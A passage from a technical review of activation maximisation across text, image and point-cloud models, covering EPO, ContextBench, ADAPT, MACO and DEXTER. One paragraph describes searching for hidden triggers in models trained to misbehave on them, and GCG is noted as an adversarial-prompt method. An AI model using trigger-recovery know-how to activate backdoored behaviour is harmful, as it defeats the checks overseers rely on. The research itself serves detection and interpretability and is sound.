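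Results differed for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues chose the neurons that responded most to it and searched for an embedding that maximised their average activation. They ranked the neurons either by activation or by activation as a share of the neuron's highest activation for any token. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the original word was the token nearest the resulting embedding.

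| Ranking | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 250 neurons | 450 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By activation | 1% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| By share of maximum | 0% | 48% | 67% | 65% |

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes words in groups of about 250 to 450 neurons. The design is partly circular, as they recognise, because they used the word to choose the neurons and then tested whether the neurons led back to it. A large group also constrains the embedding much more than one neuron does, which could explain the improvement whether or not BERT stores words in groups of that size. But the results show that gradient ascent can end near the right word without a prior or any rule that favours real tokens.

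### Two causes of failure

These searches face two separate problems. The first is that the input is discrete. In the sentence tested, the BERT neuron responded to "for" but not to similar tokens, so the search failed because no gradual path led to "for". The second problem is that some targets respond to several unrelated things. The search on Imaginet's "race" unit raised the activation, but the phrase it found mixes horses with motorbikes.

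Discreteness alone doesn't rule out gradient methods. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to recover the exact text that had produced a language model's outputs. They tested it on random sequences of one to ten tokens, using the next-token logits. Searching over embeddings recovered 24.6% of the sequences, and searching over softmax mixtures recovered about as many, 23.4%. The rate rose to 79.5% when they also shrank the token weights at every step, reset the optimiser periodically and removed one of its standard corrections. With these changes, the rate still fell from 100% for three-token sequences to 13.6% for ten-token sequences.

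Recovering a text is easier than maximising a neuron for two reasons. First, the original text reproduces the logits exactly, so its error is zero and no mixture of tokens can do better, whereas a mixture can activate a neuron more strongly than any real token, as in the two-token example. Second, the search has 50,257 numbers to match instead of a single activation to maximise. When Skapars and colleagues used 25 tokens of output text instead of logits, the recovery rate fell to 3.6%, partly because many inputs can lead to the same output. Bäuerle and Wexler's whole-layer search had the same two advantages, which may be why it worked better than their searches on single neurons.

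Most neurons in current language models mix several concepts, according to *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026). They split the weights of individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into directions that each align strongly with a small set of tokens. Removing one direction stopped the neuron from responding to the matching inputs but left its other responses intact. The single input that most activates such a neuron may show only one of these concepts or combine several.

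This second problem also affects images, as with the channel that responded to both burritos and dogs' bodies. Text can make the problem easier to spot, because separate words can name each concept, while an image may blend them into one confusing shape.

Graham and colleagues consider SAE features more precise targets than neurons, since each should ideally correspond to one concept. Using them would reduce the second problem but not the first, because a feature that responded only to "for" would still be hard to reach by gradient ascent. Running Gumbel-softmax on both neurons and SAE features in the same model would help show how much each problem contributes. None of these studies made that comparison. Graham and colleagues searched for text that activates SAE features, but they searched directly over tokens, so they changed the method as well as the target.

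## Can a search over tokens with a fluency penalty take its place?

A search that tries only real tokens doesn't need to round its result to real tokens at the end. Thompson and colleagues designed such a search for language models, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). They adapted its token swaps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 algorithm for finding adversarial prompts. EPO uses gradients only to choose which tokens to try, then measures the effect of each replacement.

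### Proposing swaps and testing them

Write t for a prompt of n tokens and f(t) for the activation of the target. EPO looks for the prompt with the highest value of

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ H(m(t₁…tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁),

where m is a language model and the cross-entropy H measures how badly m predicts each token from the ones before it. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. In the published experiments, a run works as follows:

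1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Backpropagate from L_λ to the one-hot vectors of each prompt. This estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much a swap would help.
3. List the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced at random from these lists.
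5. Run all 256 copies through the model, and for each λ keep the one with the highest L_λ.
6. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in total.

The estimate in step 2 is a straight-line approximation. If g is the gradient at one position, replacing a token with embedding e_u by one with embedding e_v should change the objective by about g·(e_v − e_u). This can be badly wrong because the two embeddings may be far apart. In the earlier example of two tokens with a peak halfway between them, the estimated gain from switching tokens is 4 and the actual gain is 0. The error would show up in step 5, when EPO runs the model on the new token.

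The best λ differs from target to target, so EPO covers a range. For one neuron, it found a prompt with an activation of 7.34 and an average cross-entropy of 3.48, and another with 10.16 and 8.16. The less fluent prompt scores higher with λ = 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99), but the more fluent one scores higher with λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.00). Their scores are equal when λ is about 0.6. The results of a run trace a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency.

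EPO often gets stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, so every 30 rounds it discards all its prompts except one and rebuilds the population from it. Ten rounds later, the prompts are typically better at every level of fluency. Some improvements remain hard to reach because they need two swaps at once. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing only one of them usually makes the text less fluent without activating the target more strongly.

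### Cross-entropy as log p(x)

For a token that actually occurs, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so adding up their logarithms gives log p(t). The objective is therefore

L_λ(t) = f(t) + (λ/n) · log p(t).

These are the activation and prior terms of the three-term update for images, without the noise. A language model computes log p(t) directly, so the search doesn't need an autoencoder to estimate the prior's gradient. However, p(t) is the probability under the model, which only approximates how common the text is in the world. In the published experiments, Pythia-12B was both the network under study and the prior. Another model can serve as the prior if it uses the same tokens, and Thompson and colleagues found that larger priors gave more understandable prompts.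 Since f(t) is an activation and not a log-probability, there is no single correct λ.

A high-probability prompt isn't necessarily typical text. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to SAE features of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. Their prompts kept beginning with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", because the model assigned them a high probability right after the marker that opens a text. These fragments came from the prior, not the features, and the researchers removed them by placing a standard chat opening before each prompt. They also point out that maximising fluency finds the peaks of the model's distribution rather than sampling from it. Graham and colleagues note that text with a very low cross-entropy often repeats one word.

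### What the search found in Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues report fluency as perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Twelve-token stretches of the Pile, Pythia's training text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The researchers therefore treat any cross-entropy below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as within the range of ordinary text.

The first search was for prompts that make "dog" the next token. It had to exclude every token containing "dog", because otherwise it often repeated the word. At a perplexity of 72, the best prompt was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a", and "dog" was 1.58 logits behind the leading alternative. At 208, a prompt beginning "canine not running" put "dog" 3.24 logits ahead. Letting the perplexity rise to 18,840 increased the lead only to 4.62.

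They then ran EPO once on each of six neurons. The table compares the best prompt overall with the best prompt whose perplexity was below 100.

| Layer | Activation, perplexity below 100 | Highest activation | Perplexity at the highest | Share kept by the fluent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 | 39% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 | 6% |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 | 73% |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 | 84% |
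| 22 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 | 48% |
| 27 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 | 66% |

Requiring fluency lowers the highest activation found far more for some neurons than for others, although the perplexity cut-off exaggerates the drop for layer 7, where a prompt with a perplexity of 112 reached an activation of 1.98. A fluent prompt can still be hard to interpret. The layer 17 prompt was "Theater® is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or", which could suggest that the neuron responds to television, advertising or lists. To find out which tokens matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. The layer 2 neuron depended on tokens near the end of its prompt, while the layer 17 neuron depended on earlier ones.

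They studied the neuron that responds to "for example" and "i.e." more closely, with 60 runs from different random prompts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A single run can therefore completely miss what the neuron responds to. Across all the runs, they also found the Spanish "ejemplo" and the abbreviation "eg".

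The researchers think that combined phrases like "example f.ie." exploit a circuit that checks for each phrase separately. The published examples are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the prompt with "example f.ie." had an activation of 7.43, while an ordinary "so for example" had 7.34 in one prompt and 10.13 in another. The surrounding tokens evidently matter a lot, so testing the idea would require changing the phrase while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

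High activations also give an incomplete picture of this neuron. Prompts unrelated to examples can excite it up to a value of about 5, and example phrases dominate only above that. The researchers couldn't work out what another neuron, in layer 3, does. Even its strongest prompts mixed words like "modules" and "subsystem" with numbered list items and the word "depending".

### Synthetic prompts against real text

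For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues also searched 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 examples with the highest activations. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average for real text, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those examples. EPO also found much higher activations in less fluent text. However, this advantage took 60 runs, and a single run might have done worse than the dataset search.

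A broader test used random directions in Pythia's residual stream, the list of 5,120 numbers per token that each layer receives and adds its output to. The researchers chose 50 directions in each of seven layers and looked for prompts that moved the stream as far as possible along each one. They compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile and with 1,024 random prompts. To put the directions on a common scale, they measured results in standard deviations above the average random prompt.

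EPO did best when there was no limit on how strange its prompts could be. When the researchers kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the two methods were broadly similar, with the dataset search slightly ahead. On these targets, EPO's advantage therefore came from text unlike anything in the dataset. A larger dataset would presumably have improved the dataset search's results relative to EPO's.

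Random directions may be an unfavourable test, since there is no reason to expect the model to represent anything along them. A direction that stands for one concept could have an ideal prompt that is both fluent and rare. Thompson and colleagues suggested SAE features as better targets for this reason. Shabalin and colleagues tried a GPT-2 feature that seems to respond to text about legalisation, and in their first run they found a mostly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than any real example. But the real examples came from only about 3 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the text in the Pythia neuron comparison.

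In another case, the researchers had inferred from real examples that one of Gemma's features responded to statements that something is prohibited. EPO's synthetic prompts for the feature were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation seemed to be wrong.

### ContextBench

Graham and colleagues built a benchmark, ContextBench, to compare methods on many more targets. Its 715 tasks are of three kinds:

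- For 205 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, write fluent text that activates the feature.
- In 500 story tasks, rewrite one sentence so that the model predicts a different word later on.
- For ten models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, find the trigger.

The features vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to one token or a whole passage. An earlier version of the benchmark had 102 features, and other papers still quote that number. The scores below appear to cover only the 102 Gemma features, because an appendix restricted to those features gives almost the same win rates as the main text.

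The benchmark's developers also extended EPO in two ways to make changes that single swaps can't. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, and has it write similar, fluent new ones. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. LLaDA cleans up the input between steps, as blurring does for images, except that it has learned what text looks like.

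For comparison, the researchers used real text from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes the dataset examples that activate each SAE feature most strongly, along with an automatically generated description of the feature. They also gave these examples and descriptions to GPT-4o and asked it to write text that would activate the feature. They counted only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, and divided each activation by the feature's highest activation in real text.

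| Method | Average activation | Features on which it beat the real examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 96.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 94.9% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95.1% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 68.8% |
| Real examples | 0.85 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17.3% |

The averages may be unreliable. No real example should score above 1, but one scored 35.4, so the scaling must have gone wrong for at least one feature. The win rates don't depend on the scaling. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57%, but its interval of 47.4% to 66.3% includes 50%.

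EPO's win rate against real text is very different from the result for random directions in Pythia. SAE features are probably better targets than random directions, but the fluency limit was also much looser. It was a cross-entropy of 9, or a perplexity of about 8,100, which is twenty times the limit in the Pythia test. The models and text lengths differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but many of the winning prompts could have been far stranger than ordinary text. The result also depends on what the search maximises. Graham and colleagues normally used the highest activation at any token. When they optimised the average over the whole text instead, EPO beat the real examples on 67% of features, and EPO-Inpainting beat them on only 50%.

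Some individual features show why synthesis can still be useful. Neuronpedia's description of one feature was misleading, because the feature responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o followed the description and failed to activate the feature, whereas EPO's variants, which had no description, succeeded. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which doesn't use EPO, reports a similar failure. The feature in that case responds to the programming language Dart, but Neuronpedia described it as web development instructions, and text written from that description didn't activate it.

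In the story tasks, EPO-Assist did better than EPO in 69% of cases. Both methods often found shortcuts. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word in eight and EPO-Assist in two. In a story about a healthcare plan, EPO made "rash" more likely by mentioning shingles, which primed the word's medical meaning instead of the intended one. These shortcuts are the text equivalents of fooling inputs, but a reader can see how they work.

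EPO mostly failed the trigger tasks. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens, because there may be no sign of progress until all the tokens are present. The researchers then replaced the output they were maximising with a direction inside the model that distinguishes text with a trigger from text without one. For one of the models, the resulting prompts produced the hidden behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. Finding that direction required examples of the trigger, so the method didn't discover an unknown trigger, but the result shows how much the search depends on what it maximises.

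### How well the gradient chooses tokens

EPO checks every swap with a forward pass, but it only checks swaps selected using the gradient. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested how good those swaps are for 50 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. They saved the intermediate prompts from GCG runs. For each prompt, they tried 64 swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and 64 drawn from tokens to which the model gave a high probability in that position.

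Among the gradient's 1,024 candidates, those near the top of the list were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. Many of the model's own suggestions that improved the prompt had poor gradients and would not have made the list. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The gradient still occasionally finds an excellent swap, and it works as a rough filter, since tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary improved the prompt more often when their gradients were good.

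The starting prompt matters too. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on 50 features, most of them difficult, several times from the same two prompts. One was text that a model had generated, and the other was random tokens. The generated text led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. Even when runs started from the same prompt, their final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest real activation.

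Their algorithm, ADAPT, addresses both problems. It begins with a beam search, which builds prompts token by token and keeps the best at each stage. The search measures activation at the last token, so it inserts likely tokens in the middle of the prompt as well as adding them at the end. If a feature responded only to the word "foo", a search that could only add to the end would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the context before the word.

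ADAPT then refines the prompts for 25 rounds. In each round, it uses either gradient-based swaps or swaps that the model considers likely, with equal probability. It divides the prompts into three groups and reserves places for each, so that variations of one good prompt can't crowd out everything else. The fluency penalty starts small and grows during the run according to

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

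where t is the round, t_mid is the round at which the penalty rises fastest and s controls how abruptly it rises.

The researchers tested ADAPT on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. They measured each prompt's activation as a ratio to the strongest example in the dataset, and as a rank among the 15 strongest. A ratio above 1 or a rank of 1 means that the synthetic prompt activates the feature more strongly than any real example. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a beam search without gradients, on 84.0%. Among the older methods, GCG did best in early layers and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. The older methods tended to fail on different features, which may explain why combining them works.

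EPO beat GCG on only 36.8% of features here, compared with 92.4% in ContextBench. The main reason is probably that Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency, while Graham and colleagues ruled out text with a very high cross-entropy, which excluded most of GCG's output. EPO also ran for only 50 rounds in the later test, instead of 150, and used them on variations of similar prompts, whereas GCG optimised six separate ones. Neither result shows which algorithm is better for finding readable prompts.

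### What the fluency penalty contributes

A fluency penalty could steer the search away from poor local peaks or make the result easier to understand. Cardoso and colleagues found no sign of the first benefit. When they added a constant penalty to GCG with weights from 0.3 to 9, higher weights reduced the activation.

To test the second, three raters, one of them an author, judged prompts that GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT had produced for 60 features. The raters saw an explanation of each feature and its strongest real examples, then scored from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the same pattern. The penalty made no significant difference to GCG's scores, but ADAPT's were significantly higher. For plain GCG, scores rose with activation (r = 0.645), and prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any real example were mostly easy to interpret.

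In DGN-AM's images, by contrast, activation didn't correlate with recognisability. Using SAE features may explain part of the difference. If a feature responds to one word, the prompt that activates it most strongly probably contains that word, however garbled the rest is. Recognition was also easier because the raters already knew what to look for, so the test doesn't show how often they could have identified a feature from the prompt alone.

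This also does not show that fluency is unimportant. ADAPT builds its first prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and about half its later rounds use such tokens too, so it has a prior over text even before its penalty takes effect. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) also found that the starting point matters. It used EPO to find prompts that move a model's activations away from directions associated with traits such as flattery. Starting from random tokens tended to produce fragments, but starting from a phrase like "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts with little loss of effect.

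Researchers disagree about how well cross-entropy measures readability. Graham and colleagues asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences from the story tasks, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the cross-entropy ranking. The sentences ranged from GPT-4o's prose to EPO's fragments, so the differences were easy to see. Saini and colleagues found that their most effective prompts were often fragmented or mixed several languages, and they do not treat low cross-entropy as evidence that a person could read the text. Both groups can be right, because cross-entropy can rank prompts correctly even if none of them reads well.

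### The cost of a prompt

An EPO run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one RTX A6000 graphics card. Shabalin and colleagues report about five minutes for their version, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds for the methods they tested on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Even at 80 seconds per feature, a single card would take 15 days to cover the 16,384 features of one of Gemma's autoencoders.

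The amount of text processed gives a rough comparison between EPO and dataset search. An EPO run tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 0.9 million tokens, and also calculates gradients. A search through 500 million tokens processes as much text as about 540 EPO runs, however many neurons it covers. With one run per neuron, EPO therefore processes less text for up to about 540 neurons. But a single run was unreliable for the "example" neuron, and with 60 runs per neuron, EPO processes less text only for up to about nine.

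For many SAE features, researchers don't need to run a new dataset search because Neuronpedia has already published the results. A newly found direction has no published results. Shabalin and colleagues recommend EPO for that situation, where someone wants to examine a few individual features during development.

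## Must the prior be learned, and must it be made for the modality?

Experiments on images and three-dimensional shapes indicate that activation maximisation needs a prior suited to the form of the input to give readable results. For images, at least, that prior doesn't have to be a trained generative model, though some methods do use one. DGN-AM's images get their realism from a trained generator, and the prompts that EPO finds get their fluency from a trained language model.

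### Shapes made of points

A point cloud describes an object as a list of points, each with three spatial coordinates. The order of the points does not matter. Tan (2023), in *Visualizing Global Explanations of Point Cloud DNNs*, tried activation maximisation on PointNet, a network that classifies point clouds. The data came from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 classes, such as cars and tables.

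Without a prior, the search mostly pushed individual points outwards. Adding an intensity penalty, a blur or total variation didn't produce recognisable objects either. Blur and total variation assume that neighbouring values should be similar, but the next point in the list may lie on the other side of the object. If a table's points alternate between the top and a leg, total variation penalises the gap between them, and a blur moves points into the empty space there. The intensity penalty ignores the order, but it pulls every point towards the origin. Tan also suspects that the network's sparse features add to the problem. PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so many points receive no gradient.

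Tan then trained three generators on real objects:

- AE is an autoencoder that compresses an object to 128 numbers and rebuilds it. Training reduces the distance between points in the original and their nearest neighbours in the copy.
- AED adds a discriminator and also compares the two objects' features inside the encoder.
- NAED adds random noise to the encoder's layers and a further comparison of features that describe the whole object.

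The search starts from the code for the average of the dataset and changes it for 20,000 steps to raise a class's logit. To score the results, Tan combined three measurements:

PC-AMS = M − (log F + log C)/2.

F is the Fréchet distance between PointNet's features for synthetic and real objects. C is the average distance from a synthetic point to the nearest point of a real object. M compares the class probabilities that the network gives to pairs of synthetic objects made for the same class, and is meant to capture both activation and variety. Higher scores are better.

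| Search on PointNet | M | F | C | PC-AMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior, random start | 1.081 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 3.85 |
| No prior, start from a real object | 1.015 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 3.57 |
| Intensity penalty | 1.001 | 0.256 | 0.139 | 2.66 |
| Blur | 1.000 | 0.420 | 0.148 | 2.38 |
| Total variation | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.376 | 2.67 |
| AE | 1.085 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 4.71 |
| AED | 1.124 | 0.018 | 0.086 | 4.37 |
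| NAED | 1.461 | 0.014 | 0.074 | 4.89 |

The generators score better, but the score is a poor measure of whether a person would recognise the object. A search with no prior scores 3.85 from a random start, well above all three pixel priors, even though Tan describes its results as almost indistinguishable to people. This is mainly because of F, which Tan found doesn't separate randomly scattered points from real objects once the points spread far enough.

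M has a different problem. It rises when the network gives different class probabilities to examples of the same class, which could mean variety or failure. Ten examples that the network classified as cars with complete certainty would get the lowest possible value, 1. NAED leads AE only because of M. Without M, AE would score 3.63 and NAED 3.44. The generators would still lead the pixel priors, which would score only 1.4 to 1.7, but C favours AE because the autoencoder was trained to minimise almost the same distance that C uses.

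The published pictures are better evidence, although Tan judged them without testing them on other people. The generators produce recognisable outlines, unlike the pixel priors. Tan's three methods also scored between 4.12 and 5.43 on two other networks, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and between 4.57 and 4.75 on a second collection of objects.

This experiment shows that priors made for pixels don't carry over to unordered points, but not that the prior has to be learned, because Tan didn't test a hand-designed prior made for points. Such a prior could penalise points far from their nearest neighbours in space, whatever their place in the list. It might fail because it would favour smooth surfaces without favouring cars, but total variation has the same weakness on photographs and still helps.

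### An image built from many resolutions

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) produces recognisable images without training a generator. Its target is CLIP, which turns both images and texts into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings. The method takes the embedding u of a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" and looks for an image I whose embedding f(I) points in the same direction, by maximising the cosine similarity between f(I) and u. Optimising the pixels directly gives the usual static.

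Their method instead writes the image as a sum of smaller pictures P_r, of r × r pixels, at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224:

I = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ_r resize₂₂₄(P_r) ).

The computer enlarges the pictures to full size, adds them together, and applies tanh to keep the result within the range of valid pixel values. Gradient ascent changes all the pictures at once.

A row of four pixels shows why this matters. Suppose the row is the sum of three components with one, two and four values, each enlarged to four pixels by copying, with the tanh left out. If the gradient for the four pixels is (1, 1, 1, 1), brightening any of them would help. Each value in the four-value component affects one pixel and moves by one step. Each value in the two-value component affects two pixels, so its gradient is 2 and it moves by two steps. The single value affects all four pixels and moves by four steps. Every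 pixel therefore changes by seven steps. If the gradient is instead (1, −1, 1, −1), the contributions cancel in the two coarser components, and each pixel changes by one step. The broad pattern grows seven times as fast as the fine one, although the objective contains no penalty on fine detail. In a full-sized image, a value in the 1 × 1 component affects 50,176 pixels.

This makes the resolution pyramid a prior, though nobody trained it. The 224 × 224 picture alone could represent any image, including static, so the method rules nothing out. It changes which images the search reaches first, and Fort and Whitaker stop after 100 steps. The assumption is that nearby positions have similar values and most of an image's energy lies in broad patterns. This is true of photographs, whose power falls roughly as 1/f² with spatial frequency f. The power of the synthetic image that Fort and Whitaker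 analysed falls in the same way.

Fort and Whitaker also average the gradient at each step over 32 copies of the image, each shifted by up to 56 pixels and overlaid with noise. They report that the pyramid and these changes work only in combination. They usually average over three CLIP models too, although one is enough. Some of the published images also depend on extra text targets. For example, the search moves away from "Optical Character Recognition" to keep the subject's name from appearing as text in the image.

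Most of this evidence consists of pictures. Fort and Whitaker did not test the images with people or measure them against those from a trained generator, and they say that quality varies between runs and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Their target is also easier than a single neuron. A neuron's activation puts no limit on what else the image contains, whereas the cosine similarity falls if the image adds something that moves its embedding in another direction. CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned images, so the target can supply much of what the picture needs. This is an advantage for explaining a network, because the content then comes from the network under study. No one has tested whether the pyramid would do as well for a neuron in the middle of a small classifier.

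Fort and Whitaker mention sound and language only as future work. A spectrogram is a grid, so one could build it from several resolutions, but a coarse cell would cover several frequency bands and mix a voice's harmonics with the gaps between them. Coarsening only the time axis might work better. A list of points has no grid to coarsen, and averaging the embeddings of two neighbouring tokens doesn't produce a token.

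### Keeping the strength of each wave

The method MACO, which VITAL outperformed on class images, rests on a more explicit assumption about photographs. Each of the waves that make up an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, set every magnitude r to its average over ImageNet and search only over the phases φ:

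φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. During the search, they average the activation over random crops and added noise.

MACO's constraint prevents a fault that Fel and colleagues measured in the older Fourier method. On a vision transformer, that method's images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, which appeared as fine clutter. The constraint also fixes the length of the input, because the squared magnitudes add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, apart from a constant factor. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length in 2009, but MACO's constraint is much stricter because it fixes the energy at each frequency separately. MACO searches over phases because experiments on perception suggest that people recognise objects by phase more than by magnitude.

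The prior is a table of average magnitudes measured from real images, so the line between hand-designed and learned isn't sharp. But with random phases, these magnitudes would give only a cloudy texture, so anything that looks like a shark has to come from the phases, which the target network determines.

To compare methods, Fel and colleagues gave the synthetic images to six other classifiers and counted how often these chose the intended class:

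| Target network | MACO | Fourier method |
|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

Görgün and colleagues later had less success with MACO on their ResNet50. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ and the settings may too. But a prior without a trained generator evidently doesn't work equally well everywhere.

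Fel and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time on FlexiViT. The full method gave an average logit of 5.12. Removing a mask that hides unimportant areas made little difference, but removing the random crops as well raised the logit to 8.18, and removing the noise too raised it to 11.7. The images became less like photographs at each stage. Fixed magnitudes, like the resolution pyramid, contribute little on their own. Without crops or noise, MACO was only slightly better than a Fourier method that also lacked them on one measure of realism (707 against 736, where lower is better) and slightly worse on another (325 against 313).

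In one test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and tried to choose the copy that would excite an output unit more. Those who had studied MACO's images did better than those who had studied images from the Fourier method. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no synthetic images.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a revealing image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural photographs. If a network relied on a fine, repetitive texture, MACO could place the texture but couldn't make it stronger than in an average photograph.

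Fixing the Fourier magnitudes to an average is mathematically possible for audio too, but it would be a bad prior for some sounds. Changing only the phases of a photograph can turn a shark into a flower. But much of a recorded vowel's identity depends on its magnitudes, which determine which frequencies are loud. Fixing the magnitudes of a short waveform to the average for all speech would prevent any vowel from having its own formants.

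### Diffusion models

*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) introduced the kind of search DEXTER uses, in which the gradient passes through a diffusion model to a soft prompt. It uses a fast version of the model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, because backpropagating through hundreds would take too much computation. It also draws new starting noise at every optimisation step. With fixed noise, the prompt would fit a single image and lose its ability to produce others.

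Searching for "bee" on CaffeNet gave flowers without a bee, whereas DGN-AM gave bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM hides such associations because it can only reproduce the data its generator learned from. That claim is too strong, since Nguyen and colleagues report in their 2019 survey that the generator can also draw blurry and cut-up images unlike anything in its training data. A diffusion model also depends on training data, though it has far more. Pennisi and colleagues report that some searches get stuck and give unclear images, depending on the random start.

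The best-tested diffusion prior is *DEXTER*, which comes from the same research group. It makes the prompt readable by inserting real words:

1. A soft prompt enters BERT together with a sentence that has blanks in it, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. BERT fills the blanks, and Gumbel-softmax turns its choices into single words while still passing a gradient.
3. Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence.
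4. The classifier's response to the image produces a gradient, which changes only the soft prompt.

The gradient reaching the soft prompt was too weak to guide the search. The researchers therefore recorded which word had worked best on average in each blank, and added a loss that pushed BERT towards that word.

They tested the finished prompts on a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Stable Diffusion generated 100 images for each of 30 ImageNet classes, and the table gives the percentage that the classifier assigned to the intended class. People had previously labelled the five most important features of each class as either belonging to the object or incidental to it. All five were incidental in 15 of the classes, such as "snorkel", and belonged to the object in the other 15, such as "tiger".

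| Prompt | Incidental features | Object's own features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER without the added loss | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

Stable Diffusion reaches 64.7% from the class name alone, with no search. The search adds almost nothing for classes that the network recognises by the object itself. It helps with the other classes by finding the surroundings that the network relies on, although results there vary widely between classes. The DiffExplainer row is also less damaging than it looks, because it tests captions rather than the original soft prompts.

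The researchers gave the search a wrong first word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", to check whether a bad start would mislead it. The average was 76.8%, about the same as before, so the search recovers from a poor starting word. The experiment doesn't test whether Stable Diffusion's own tendencies shape the images, since the same model generated them in both conditions.

In one study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with the regions of real photographs that excited particular hidden features. They more often found similarities of meaning or context in DEXTER's images, and of shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. This fits Zhou and colleagues' objection to prompts, since a soft prompt can specify a texture that has no name more precisely than a list of words can.

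The researchers call DEXTER "data-free" because it needs none of the classifier's training images. It still depends on BERT, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, all trained on very large datasets. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class, compared with 40 seconds for a VITAL image.

### Classes the generator has never seen

A learned prior can fail if the target unit detects something absent from the generator's training data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization*, found that most methods that search a pretrained GAN then return whichever known class excites the unit most. If the generator had never seen a zebra, for instance, the search for "zebra" might return a horse. The image would look realistic and activate the unit, so the researcher could not tell from it that the search had failed.

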